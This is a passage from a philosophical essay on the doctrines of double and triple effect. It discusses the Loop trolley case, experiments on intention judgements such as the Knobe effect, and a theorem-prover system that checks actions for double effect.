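Liao accepts that the host's goal may be to have fun, because the fun does not depend on her friends' feeling indebted, even if she would not otherwise think it worth the mess. But he finds it implausible that the bystander's goal is to prevent the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*. The bystander has the same reason to prevent it from hitting them from behind, which would be as lethal and might even happen sooner. His goal is to keep the trolley from hitting them at all, and turning the trolley does nothing to achieve that unless the man stops it.

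Otsuka also accepts Kamm's description of the party. He explains that nobody does something in order to deal with the bad consequences of doing it, so the host cannot be throwing a party in order to have its mess cleaned up. In Loop, however, apart from the fact that the man will stop the trolley, diverting it does not lessen the threat to the five. So the bystander has no independent reason to divert it, whereas the man with the corkscrew has a good reason to carry in the dessert.

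Kamm answers the objection that one trolley cannot pose two threats with her Wagon case. The diverted trolley stops on a button that starts a wagon, which would go round the loop and kill the five if it did not hit the man. Kamm thinks that adding a second vehicle makes no moral difference, and she concludes that a second threat does not require one. Liao replies that if the cases are morally alike, this may be because the second vehicle does not create a second threat either. Otsuka takes this view of Wagon, arguing that if the diverted trolley starts a wagon that will kill the five, the trolley is still as dangerous to them as it was.

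Norcross shows what else we would have to accept if we counted threats as Kamm does. Suppose there is no side track, but a very large man is about to cross the line. At its present speed, the trolley will miss him and kill the five. The bystander can speed it up so that it hits the man and stops. The bystander could then say that speeding up the trolley removed the danger of the five being hit at the original speed, and that the collision merely prevented a new danger, being hit at a higher speed. Nobody would accept this description. Norcross judges acts by their consequences alone, but he suspects that most philosophers who don't would object to speeding up the trolley. Kamm would have to explain why changing the trolley's direction creates a new threat but changing its speed does not.

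Pruss (2022) raises a further objection in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*. He doubts that the second problem in Loop exists. If the bystander did not know about the man, the loop would be a good reason not to divert the trolley. But once he knows the man is there, he knows the five are in no danger from behind, so there is nothing for the man's death to defeat. The mess at the party, by contrast, exists until somebody cleans it up. Pruss concedes that this does not prove that the bystander intends to hit the man. He is more troubled by the supposed goal, since there is nothing particularly bad about being hit from the front.

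These objections seem to me decisive against Kamm's use in Loop of the distinction between "because" and "in order to", though they don't refute the distinction itself. Her argument requires a goal that diverting the trolley would achieve even if the man were not there, and the only such goal she can find is one nobody has reason to pursue for its own sake.

### Passing the nuts

Liao also argues that someone can intend an effect without showing the first two of Bratman's marks, at least as Kamm interprets them. At a party, a guest's mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray. The guest notices that it contains nuts to which his enemy has a deadly allergy. The enemy does not know that the nuts are there. The guest had no previous plan to kill anyone and has not looked for a means of doing so, and etiquette requires him to pass the tray. Yet when he passes it, he clearly intends to kill. He would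 still intend this even if he would not have gone to any trouble to arrange the death, or tried again had his enemy declined the nuts.

Liao does not make the same complaint about Bratman's third mark, which does identify the guest's intention. The guest cannot pass the tray as a way of killing his enemy and also plan to warn him about the nuts. The third mark gives a fairly clear result in Loop as well. Suppose the man on the side track could jump clear if somebody shouted. In Switch, the bystander can divert the trolley and shout, as the tactical bomber might drop warning leaflets before his raid. In Loop, a bystander who wants the five to live has to keep quiet, because if the man jumped clear, the trolley would continue around the loop and kill them.

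Kamm replies in effect that the bystander might shout anyway to give the man a chance to escape, and if the man doesn't escape, the five will live. This plan is consistent, but it requires a bystander who is willing to undo his own rescue of the five. Kamm has him reason that if he could save the man and did not, "we would be intending his being hit". Most people who would divert the trolley to save the five presumably would not then pull the man off the track. By Kamm's own standard, a bystander who had that chance and refused it would intend the collision, and triple effect would not excuse him.

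### Why the distinction should matter

Kamm also has to show that acting because of a harm is easier to justify than acting in order to bring it about. Liao doubts this even in the party case, because the host's plan succeeds only if she does something that makes her friends feel obliged to her, and it would be more respectful to ask for their help. Kamm replies that the guests make the mess, so by cleaning it up they only remove a threat that they present, and leave the host no better off than she would have been without them. Liao answers that friends try to do more than leave one another no worse off.

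Liao illustrates the problem with a dinner. We want to invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. We would not suggest it if we expected to pay, but we know the invitation will please him so much that he will insist on paying. We invite him because he will pay, but our goal is still to have a good time with him. Yet we seem to be using him for his money. It does not help much if we resolve to reach for the bill, say nothing about its size and refuse his first offer. Liao compares this resolution to the bystander's unwillingness to give the trolley an extra push.

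A defender might say that the dinner is wrong because we are not candid with the friend, and that the railway case involves no such lack of candour. That is a fair reply to the example, but if it is wrong to treat a man as available for achieving our ends, it is still hard to see why we may treat him as available for removing an obstacle to them. The man on the side track also has a stronger complaint than the rich friend, because the friend at least gets some enjoyment from the dinner.

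In *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010), Masek defends a distinction like Kamm's in a different way. On his strict definition, an agent intends an effect if and only if it is his end or he believes that it belongs to the causal sequence that will result in his end. An effect can motivate an action without being intended in this sense. Masek argues that the difference matters because whether an action is permissible depends at least partly on how it forms the agent's character. He illustrates his position with contrived cases but says that it does not depend on our intuitions about them.

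Masek's definition fits the party case, since the friends have their fun before anyone feels obliged to clean up. But it helps Kamm with Loop only if we accept her description of the bystander's goal. If his goal is that the five survive, he must believe that the collision is part of the causal sequence leading to their survival, so by this definition he intends the collision. Masek's view about character will also not persuade Thomson or Scanlon, who assess the act separately from the agent.

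In an earlier post from 2020, Pruss suggested that triple effect might be double effect with a generous reading of the proportionality condition, rather than a separate doctrine. On this reading, good results of a foreseen harm can count in favour of an act even if the agent does not intend those results.

In Pruss's example, Alice's leg is trapped under a tree, and she will lose it unless you move the tree at once. Nearby, a bear is about to eat Bob, and you can do nothing to stop it. If you move the tree, the bear will notice Carl and eat him instead. Saving a leg does not normally justify causing a death, but Pruss thinks you may free Alice because Carl's death saves Bob. You intend only to save Alice's leg, which is a serious good. Pruss would not let you cause the same change of victim just to pick up a penny.

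This proposal keeps what is most plausible in Kamm's doctrine without introducing a third relation between an agent and an effect. It also explains why Loop remains a problem. In a 2011 post, Pruss had argued that the bystander faces a dilemma. Either he intends the man's body to absorb the trolley's energy, and so intends the man to be hit, or he intends some slight benefit to the five that does not depend on the man, such as living a little longer before the trolley arrives. In the second case, he kills someone for a trivial good, and the lives saved as a result cannot make up for it.

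One of Kamm's own cases fits her doctrine better than Loop does. A trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people. If a bystander diverts the trolley, it cannot loop back, but it will gently push a man into the path of the tractor, which will kill him and stop. This case really does involve two threats, and diverting the trolley removes one of them. The bystander could say that his primary reason for diverting the trolley is to remove that threat, and that the man's death only prevents the tractor from making the rescue pointless. Yet Norcross quotes the case as one in which Kamm thinks it impermissible to divert the trolley. If she is right, it is not enough to avoid intending a harm, and some other principle must explain why she permits the diversion in Loop but forbids it here.

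Norcross thinks Kamm is wrong about the tractor. He imagines that the man stands on the side track from the start, as in Switch, and that a diverted trolley would cut off his head, which would roll down a slope and stop the tractor. Most people would let the bystander divert the trolley if there were no tractor. Norcross finds it absurd that diverting it should become wrong because the man's death would help save the five. A defender of double effect can reply that the tractor changes the bystander's plan, because the five can no longer survive without the man's death. But Norcross's example makes it harder to believe that this change wrongs the man, who loses his life in the same way whether or not the tractor is coming.

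The most radical response is to give up both doctrines. *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (Markoč 2016) argues that an agent's intention is never a fundamental reason why an act is permissible or forbidden, though it may show what kind of person the agent is. Markoč does not think that Thomson's and Scanlon's best-known arguments establish this, and he rejects, for example, the complaint that it is odd for people to consider their own intentions when deciding what to do. He argues instead from the failure of attempts to show that intentions matter. The difficulties with Loop support him to some extent, but someone who thinks that the bystander acts wrongly can regard them as difficulties for Kamm alone.

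### Whether people agree about Loop

Thomson and Kamm both treat it as settled that the bystander may divert the trolley. Kamm advises philosophers to examine their own judgements about many cases instead of conducting surveys, because she thinks one person's careful analysis will achieve more. Norcross objects that he has met almost nobody who shares some of the judgements on which her arguments depend. His objection does not apply to Loop, where he agrees with her. According to Otsuka, most philosophers who have expressed a view on Loop also agree with her. Ordinary people are more divided about the case.

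Feltz and May compare the Harvard results with John Mikhail's earlier figures and with two later studies, Zimmerman's from 2013 and a then-unpublished one by May. In all four studies, participants judged whether the bystander may divert the trolley in Loop and in Man-in-Front, where a heavy object behind the man would have stopped the trolley anyway. The table gives the percentage who said he may.

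| Study | Loop | Man-in-Front | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% | 14 |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% | 16 |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| May | 77% | 77% | 0 |

Mikhail's and Hauser's results support the weaker version of double effect. The two later studies support Thomson, since people treated the man's role in stopping the trolley as irrelevant. They also fit Kamm's doctrine, which implies that the bystander need not intend the death in either case. Zimmerman's result is less informative than May's because 89% approved of both acts, which left little room for a difference to appear. Feltz and May's larger analysis, which covers many other pairs of cases, still finds a small average effect.

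Results for Loop itself vary even more across studies. Approval ranges from 48% to 89%, although the case and the question are supposed to be the same. Differences in wording and participants may account for much of this. Even so, about half of the people in one study did not share the reaction of a philosopher who writes that diverting the trolley "seems permissible."

Intuitions about Loop also depend on what people have just read, as Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011) found in *Putting the Trolley in Order*. According to Andow's (2019) summary in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, people thought it more permissible to divert the trolley in Loop if they had just read Switch than if they had just read a story in which pressing a button moves a platform and carries an innocent person into the trolley's path. Nobody pushes anyone by hand in that story,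 so muscular force cannot explain the difference.

A likely explanation is that Loop resembles both of the other stories, so readers see it as another case of whichever they have just read, either diverting a trolley or using a person as a brake. A defender of double effect could say that readers who see a human brake have noticed the morally important feature. But a defender of Thomson could say the same about readers who see a diversion, and the intuition itself gives no reason to prefer either view. Liao and colleagues conclude that the finding undermines the use of intuitions about Loop as evidence.

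That conclusion weakens Thomson's argument most directly, because she asks us to abandon a general principle because of this one case. It also makes triple effect less necessary, since Kamm introduces the doctrine to explain a verdict that people may give only in certain contexts. Masek is less affected, since he says his defence does not rest on such verdicts.

Some philosophers have hoped that simpler moral judgements would be more stable than verdicts about what to do. Someone might change her mind about whether to divert the trolley but still agree that one person's death is a reason against diverting it and that saving five is a reason for doing so. Andow tested this in three experiments with 320, 246 and 300 participants. Some read Loop after Switch, and others read it after a story in which someone pushes a man off a bridge.

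In the first experiment, the order slightly changed how strongly people endorsed one consideration relative to the other. In the second, it made no significant difference. The third, which had the clearest wording, asked whether each fact was "at least one moral reason" for or against acting. People who had read Switch first agreed more strongly overall. For example, 93% of them accepted that saving five people was a reason to divert the trolley, compared with 84% of those who had read about the push first. A majority accepted both considerations in every version, so these judgements are not arbitrary, but the order of the stories can affect them.

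Norcross has seen larger shifts in his own classes, using a case devised by the philosopher Peter Unger. A trolley is heading for six people. A bystander can let it kill them, divert it towards three others, stop it with a second trolley whose two passengers will die, or stop it by steering a large man on remote-controlled roller skates into its path. Norcross gave a random half of each class all four options while the other half waited outside. Between 75% and 85% of the first half said the bystander may use the man on skates. He then gave the other half only the first and last options, and in all but one class between 65% and 75% said the bystander may not. These polls were informal, but the man's death is plainly a means in both versions. When Norcross asked, every student said the two extra options made no moral difference.

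## The chairman and the accident: how people decide what was intended

In the trolley experiments, the researchers decided which deaths were means and which were side effects, and the participants only judged the acts. To apply double effect, people must first work out what the agent intended and then use the answer to decide whether he acted permissibly. Some experiments suggest that people also reason in the other direction, and are more likely to say that an agent brought about an effect intentionally if they already disapprove of it. If so, the fact that people's verdicts fit the doctrine is weaker evidence for the doctrine than it seems.

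### A chairman who does not care

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is equally indifferent.

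Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the help said that he helped it intentionally. Yet both chairmen know what will happen and act only for profit. The harm and the help are both side effects by Foot's definition.

Knobe found the same pattern when he gave 42 people a military story. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill orders his squad to the top, which moves the men either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. In the first version, 77% said he intentionally put them in the line of fire, while in the second, 30% said he intentionally took them out of it.

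Participants also rated how much blame or praise the agent deserved, from 0 to 6. Across the two experiments, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave higher ratings were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise may explain why people use the word differently in the two stories. The correlation alone can't establish this, since people may blame an agent more because they think he acted intentionally. But something must make them think so in one story and not in the other, and the stories differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad.

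Gilbert Harman had pointed out in 1976 that our attitude to a side effect can influence whether we call it intentional. Psychologists now call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. It has replicated well in large samples. *Many labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 published findings, testing each in about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. According to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, answers to the chairman stories differed by 1.75 standard deviations in that project, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's original. That is about four times the highest estimate for the means principle in studies without a difference in contact.

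At least one study did not find the effect. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave sixteen stories to 416 Iranian students, 26 for each story. Both the stories and the population were new, so either could be the reason.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* argues that emotion leads people to call bad side effects intentional, while a sense of what is statistically normal leads them to deny that good ones are. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not explain morality's influence on these judgements. *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* (Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues, 2015) found that four- and five-year-olds show the effect, and that it is not specific to moral harms and benefits. People may therefore be responding to the breaking of norms in general,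 not only moral ones.

### The wildflower

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McIntyre uses a trolley case to show why this matters for double effect. Someone saves a rare wildflower growing on the line by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills a workman. If you would say that he intended the workman's death in order to spare the flower, but that the bystander in Switch merely foresees the death on the side track, your moral judgement has influenced your description. The two agents do the same thing, and in both cases the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.

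This threatens to make the doctrine circular. Its defenders say that diverting the trolley in Switch is permissible partly because the death is a side effect. If people call the death a side effect because they already think the diversion is permissible, the explanation assumes what it is supposed to explain. People would still associate permissible harms with side effects and impermissible ones with means, but double effect would not explain their moral judgements.

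People who apply the doctrine's conditions can avoid the circle, because they don't need to exaggerate what an agent intended in order to condemn the act. Neither agent intends the workman's death by Bratman's marks of intention, since neither has any reason to try again if he jumps clear. The person who saves the flower therefore causes the death as a side effect, and the proportionality condition forbids this because a flower isn't worth a man's life. Foot's oil merchants acted wrongly for the same kind of reason.

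But people may not apply the doctrines in this way. McIntyre reports no survey of answers to the wildflower question, but the chairman experiments make it likely that many people would say the workman's death was intentional. Jurors and hospital committees have to decide what someone intended when they already have an opinion about what she did. If they disapprove of a doctor giving a large dose of morphine, they may be more likely to conclude that she was trying to kill her patient, and then cite that intention as the reason for their disapproval.

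*How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts* argues that discoveries about how people apply a concept such as intentionality do not inform philosophical arguments about it. This protects Bratman's account of plans, which doesn't depend on how most people use a word. It is less helpful to those who defend double effect because it explains common intuitions, since those intuitions may include a judgement about intention that the moral verdict has already affected.

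### "Intentionally" and "intention"

Defenders of the doctrine can also object that Knobe asked the wrong question, because people may say "intentionally" when they mean only "knowingly", as Bratman did when describing the tactical bomber.

Adams and Steadman raised a version of this objection, and Knobe tested it on 63 people in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*. He asked some whether the chairman had harmed or helped the environment intentionally, and others whether it was the chairman's intention to do so. The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

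| Question | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his intention to do it? | 29% | 0% |

Most people denied that the chairman had an intention to harm the environment, which supports the defenders. The original result is therefore much less threatening to the doctrine than it looks. People readily say that someone caused a bad side effect "intentionally", but the doctrine relies on whether the person had an intention to cause it.

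But the difference between the stories remained when Knobe asked about intention. The 29% is probably only five people out of seventeen, too few to be strong evidence alone. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of this research, reports that other studies have also found that people more often say the chairman *intended* the outcome when it is harmful. People are also more likely to say that he *knew* about a harmful outcome, although the vice-president tells both chairmen equally plainly what will happen, and ambiguity in the word "intentionally" cannot explain that difference.

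Adams and Steadman also suggested that people avoid saying "he didn't do it intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. Knobe therefore looked for a test that did not use the word "intentionally". We accept "in order to" only for things that people do intentionally. If someone stumbles on his way to the refrigerator, for example, it sounds wrong to say that he tripped in order to get a beer. Knobe asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment in order to increase profits. On a scale from −3 (wrong) to +3 (right), the average was +0.6 for "harmed" and −1 for "helped".

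Knobe concluded that the asymmetry is not just a matter of conversational politeness. The result also creates a more direct problem for double effect, because people were slightly inclined to accept that the chairman harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits. That phrase describes the harm as his means, although it was a side effect that contributed nothing to the profits. Kamm's doctrine relies on the same phrase to separate what an agent aims at from what merely helps persuade him to act. However, the average rating of +0.6 is close to the middle of the scale, so it shows hesitation more than agreement.

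Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments* that agents' intentions affected whether people judged their acts wrong, while the order of the good and bad effects affected whether people classified the acts as killings. They say these results undermine the claim that a prior moral judgement determines whether people see an effect as intentional or as a side effect.

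Knobe's stories are also limited as evidence about double effect, because the chairman and the lieutenant both say they do not care about the harm. The people the doctrine is meant to excuse usually regret the harm and try to keep it small. Participants may have been reacting partly to the callousness, and they might describe a tactical bomber differently if he worried about the children.

### Rocks instead of climbers

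Researchers need morally neutral stories to test whether people distinguish means from side effects before reaching a moral verdict. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, wrote such stories by altering those Cushman had used in 2006. In one original, a man driving five dying patients to hospital knocks a climber off a cliff with a cord hanging from his car. In the altered version, he is driving to the theatre and the cord knocks off a rock.

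Twenty people read the original stories and twenty read the harmless ones. For each story they rated how far the agent caused the outcome, how far he intended it and whether the act was permissible. As before, each pair of stories differed in only one respect. The table shows how much higher people rated intention in the first story of each kind of pair, on a seven-point scale.

| Pair | Lives at stake | Only objects and minor preferences at stake |
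|---|---|---|
| Means and side effect | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Contact and no contact | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Action and omission | 1.40 | 0.69 |

When the stories were harmless, people thought the acts equally permissible but still saw more intention behind an outcome that was a means than behind a side effect. Their moral verdicts can't explain this difference, and this is the best available evidence that the distinction between means and side effects doesn't simply follow from moral disapproval.

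With contact, the influence ran in the opposite direction. People were more inclined to think the agent intended a death if he had touched the person who died, but touching an object made no difference to how far they thought he intended the outcome. Cushman and Young infer that people made the moral judgement first and that it affected what they said about the agent's mind. So people seem to have a way of recognising intentions that does not depend on morality, but their moral judgements can still distort the result.

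Even in the harmless stories, people gave side effects an average rating of 4.03, where 4 meant the agent intended the outcome to "some" extent. So ordinary judgements of intention seem to come in degrees. Philosophers who use the strict definition would say a side effect isn't intended at all.

Cushman and Young next tested whether the difference in perceived intention produces the difference in moral judgement. About 500 people read stories online, including one about a burglar running from a policeman. In one version, he knocks a barrel into a bystander so that the policeman will have to stop and help. In another, he knocks it over so that the policeman will have to dive out of the way, and it also hits a bystander. The researchers varied whether the burglar harmed the bystander knowingly, expected to harm him but failed, or harmed him by accident. These are the average ratings for all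 the stories, on a scale from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (very wrong).

| | Means | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knowingly causes the harm | 5.75 | 5.44 |
| The agent expects to cause it, but no harm occurs | 5.34 | 4.67 |
| The agent causes it by accident | 2.37 | 2.76 |

If people object to harmful means because they see more intention in them, the objection should survive when the harm fails to occur and disappear when the harm is accidental. The results roughly fit this prediction. In the accidental cases, participants did not judge harm more harshly when it served as a means, and their ratings went slightly the other way. This also bears on Roughley's criticism of Mangan's third condition, which, read literally, concerns only what causes what. Participants seem to have agreed with Roughley that a harm's causal role doesn't make an act worse unless the agent planned it.

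The difference when the agent knowingly caused harm was 0.31, smaller than in the trolley stories. Cushman and Young suggest that people condemned the burglar harshly in any case because he was acting for himself. In a third experiment, they compared judgements of wrongness and punishment. The gap between means and side effects was about the same for both, but the gap between actions and omissions was larger for punishment, which depends more on who caused the harm. This fits their view that the distinction between means and side effects affects judgements through intention, and the distinction between actions and omissions mainly through causation.

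Cushman and Young conclude that people may not need a special moral rule about means and side effects. A general ability to recognise what someone intends, together with a simple rule against harming people intentionally, could be enough. Some versions of the moral grammar that Mikhail and others have proposed do include a rule that refers directly to means and side effects. The simpler account suits defenders of double effect quite well, since they have always said that the cases differ in what the agent intends.

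Cushman and Young point out that philosophers often derive principles from consistent patterns of intuition, and may turn a feature of how people understand events into a moral rule. People see more intention behind a useful effect than behind a useless one, even when the effect involves only objects. This explains why the distinction feels natural, but not whether it should affect what we may do to one another.

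### Wrong acts and deserved punishment

Knobe's participants judged blame, whereas the doctrine of double effect is about whether an act is permissible. This matters because people give intention more weight in some kinds of moral judgement than in others.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men who drive home drunk and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, and Peter kills a child. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a fine of $250 and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. Most of us think they acted equally wrongly but would hesitate to give them the same punishment.

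To separate what an agent wants from what she expects, Cushman wrote stories with eight versions each. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or wants only to weld the metal. She either expects the heat to burn her partner or expects no injury. Her partner either gets burned or happens to let go of the hot metal in time. Cushman asked each of four groups of 160 people a different question. The table shows how much of the variation in their ratings each factor explained.

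| Question | What she expected | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgements of wrongness and permissibility depended almost entirely on Jenny's state of mind, while blame and punishment also depended on whether she hurt anyone. This supports the distinction between judging an act and judging a person, which both defenders and critics of double effect draw. It also means researchers testing the doctrine should ask about permissibility. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, agree that people prioritise mental states when judging wrongness, but add that an outcome can change what people think the agent had in mind. The actual outcome may therefore have more influence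 than the 3% suggests, at least where a story leaves the agent's thoughts unstated.

Cushman explains the pattern with two mental processes. One traces the harm to the person who caused it and contributes mostly to blame and punishment. The other traces the act to the beliefs and desires behind it and produces judgements of wrongness. The two can compete. In a further experiment, Brown tries to kill a rival runner, Smith, by putting poppy seeds on his salad, mistakenly believing that Smith is allergic to them. In one version, Smith is unharmed. In the other, he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic.

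Brown does the same thing with the same intention in both versions. Yet 34.5% of people would give him no punishment if the hazelnuts killed Smith, compared with 19.5% if Smith survived. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%. In Cushman's explanation, which he calls "blame blocking", a death with another cause draws attention away from Brown, so some people never consider what he was trying to do. Those who did punish him chose similar sentences in both versions. The printed version of the second story mistakenly gives Brown the hazelnut allergy, which may have confused some participants if they saw the same text. But Cushman had found a similar effect with the earlier stories.

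Whether Jenny expected the burn affected judgements of wrongness and permissibility about three times as much as whether she wanted it. This is consistent with double effect, which doesn't excuse Jenny even when the burn is a side effect that she expects but does not want. Finishing a sculpture is not a good enough reason to burn somebody's hand, so she fails the proportionality condition whatever she intends. A test of the doctrine would have to give Jenny a much better reason for welding.

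### Accident and purpose in ten societies

Double effect depends on the difference between aiming at a harm and only expecting it. Psychologists often cite a different contrast, between deliberate and accidental harm, as proof that intention matters to moral judgement. Intention does matter, but deliberate and accidental harm also differ in foresight. If Jenny burns her partner by accident, she neither expects the injury nor aims at it. If she burns her partner as a means, for instance to make her partner drop out of the class, she does both. Someone who thought that only foresight mattered would also judge the accident more leniently. To separate double effect from a simple rule against knowingly harming people, we have to compare the second case with one in which Jenny expects the burn but does not aim at it.

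If a community judged deliberate and accidental harms alike, it would probably not draw a finer distinction among the deliberate ones. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, looked for such communities. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community.

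Each participant heard four stories, about someone who struck another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. Some stories specified whether the person acted deliberately or by accident. Others gave him a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it, and participants had to infer what he intended. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and how it would affect his reputation.

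Across all ten societies, a deliberate or motivated act had about five times the odds of receiving a judgement one step more severe on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well. For the food taboo it was only 1.5, which was not quite statistically significant. The effect of intention also varied greatly between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect in Yasawa, in the Pacific, or among the Himba. Anthropologists have reported that some Pacific societies discourage people from speculating about why others act as they do, which could explain the result in Yasawa.

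Barrett and colleagues conclude that the great weight Westerners give to intention may be a product of fairly recent cultural history. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* argues that the study has serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. The samples were also small. Of the roughly 32 people in each society, only about eight heard about a deliberate poisoning and about eight about an accidental one, so a failure to find a difference there does not show that people ignore intention. Still, the variation is a reason not to call the means principle universal on the basis of web surveys, even one that covers 42 countries, because they reach few people who live as the Himba do.

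The societies agreed more closely about excuses. Barrett and colleagues told participants about a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket of water and put out a fire. People in every society, including Yasawa, judged him much less harshly than a man who hit someone without such a reason. He strikes deliberately whether he is defending himself or trying to put out the fire, so a lack of intention cannot explain why people excuse him. These judgements are closer to the proportionality condition than to the means principle, because they depend on whether the man had a good enough reason.

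## A theorem prover that checks actions for double effect

People can apply double effect while leaving "intend" and "means" a little vague, but a computer program needs an exact test for each. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) was an early attempt to supply such tests. It expressed the doctrine's conditions in formal logic and used a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to check whether an imagined act meets them.

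They chose double effect partly because they thought experiments had shown that people follow it. They cite the Harvard web survey as finding that people of all backgrounds made choices that agreed with the doctrine. The answers about Loop show that this claim overstates the result. The system is still worth studying because it shows how much a programmer has to decide before a machine can apply the doctrine.

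### The clauses in words and in symbols

An act complies with the doctrine, on their account, if it meets all of these requirements:

- The act is not forbidden. The user supplies a ranking of acts as forbidden, neutral or obligatory.
- Its net benefit is greater than some positive threshold. The user supplies the threshold and a value for each effect.
- The agent intends a good effect.
- The agent intends no bad effect.
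- No bad effect is a means to a good one.
- If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act.

The last requirement is their fifth clause, because they give the two requirements about intention a single number. They express all the other requirements in a logic they call the deontic cognitive event calculus. An event calculus records which states of the world an event starts and ends. Theirs adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do.

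These operators prevent mistakes that come from swapping two names for the same thing, which ordinary logic allows. Suppose a hunter intends to shoot whatever is moving behind a bush, not knowing that it is his friend. A program that treated "intends to shoot" as an ordinary relation could swap the descriptions and conclude that he intends to shoot his friend.

In the table, Γ stands for all the statements the user has given the program about the world and the agent. Γ ⊢ p means the prover can derive p from them, and Γ ⊬ p means it cannot. O marks what the agent ought to do and I what it intends. The value of a state f at a moment y is μ(f, y), the threshold is γ, and H is the last moment considered. The symbol ▷ means "is a means to".

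| Clause | In words | In symbols, slightly simplified |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The act is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ O(the agent does not act) |
| F2 | The net benefit exceeds the threshold | Γ ⊢ Σ [ (sum of μ(f, y) over states the act starts) − (sum of μ(f, y) over states it ends) ] > γ, adding up every moment y after the act until H |
| F3a | The agent intends a good effect | Γ ⊢ I(g) for at least one good effect g |
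| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(b) for every bad effect b |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬(b ▷ g) for every bad effect b and good effect g |

Ending a bad state counts as a good effect, and ending a good state counts as a bad one. The paper prints F1 with an extra negation sign in front of O. This is surely a slip, because read literally, the formula would let an act pass only if the prover could not show that the act was permitted.

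An act passes F3b when the prover fails to find a bad intention. If the prover's input omits the terror bomber's intention to kill civilians, his act passes.

F2 covers only part of the proportionality condition. It subtracts harm from benefit, so killing one person to save two scores the same as killing a thousand to save a thousand and one. No clause compares the act with its alternatives, so the program could classify killing one person to save two as permissible even if the agent could have saved the two by shouting a warning.

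Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left the clause about regret out of the program because it requires reasoning about what the agent would do if things were different. In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), they divided the clause into a desire that the situation were different and a belief that in a different situation the agent would not perform the act. They also proposed a rule for proving that q would have been true if p had been. The prover picks a set of its statements that is consistent with p, then derives q from that set and p. They said this would make it possible to formalise the clause, but *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) still left it for future work.

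The clause would probably add little. Bennett's terror bomber is as reluctant to kill as his tactical bomber, so both could satisfy it. The two researchers also paraphrase it as requiring that the act be unavoidable. That requirement is more useful, but it is a different one, because people often regret things they could have avoided.

### Deleting the victim

An event calculus does not say when one effect is a means to another, so the system needs a separate test. The idea is that a harm is a side effect if we could remove the things involved in it and still obtain the good effect. The test has three steps:

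1. List the things that the description of the harm mentions. If the harm is a man's death, the list contains the man.
2. Delete every statement in Γ that mentions anything on the list.
3. See whether the good effect still comes about. If it does, the harm is a side effect. If it does not, the harm is a means.

The printed formula has another slip at the second step. It defines the set of statements that do *not* mention the man and subtracts this set from Γ, which leaves only the statements that do mention him. The explanation in the text and the reported results both require removing the statements that mention him instead.

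Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried the system on simplified versions of Switch and Footbridge. A trolley is heading for two people at positions 4 and 5 on the main track, and one other person is at risk. Each death is worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

In this version of Switch, the agent can divert the trolley at position 3 onto a side track where the third person stands. If we delete every statement about him, the side track is empty, the switch still diverts the trolley, and the two people live. His death is therefore a side effect, and the act complies with the doctrine.

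In this version of Footbridge, the agent can push the third person onto position 3 of the main track, where he will stop the trolley. Deleting every statement about him also deletes the push, so the trolley continues to positions 4 and 5 and kills both people. His death is therefore a means, and the act fails F4.

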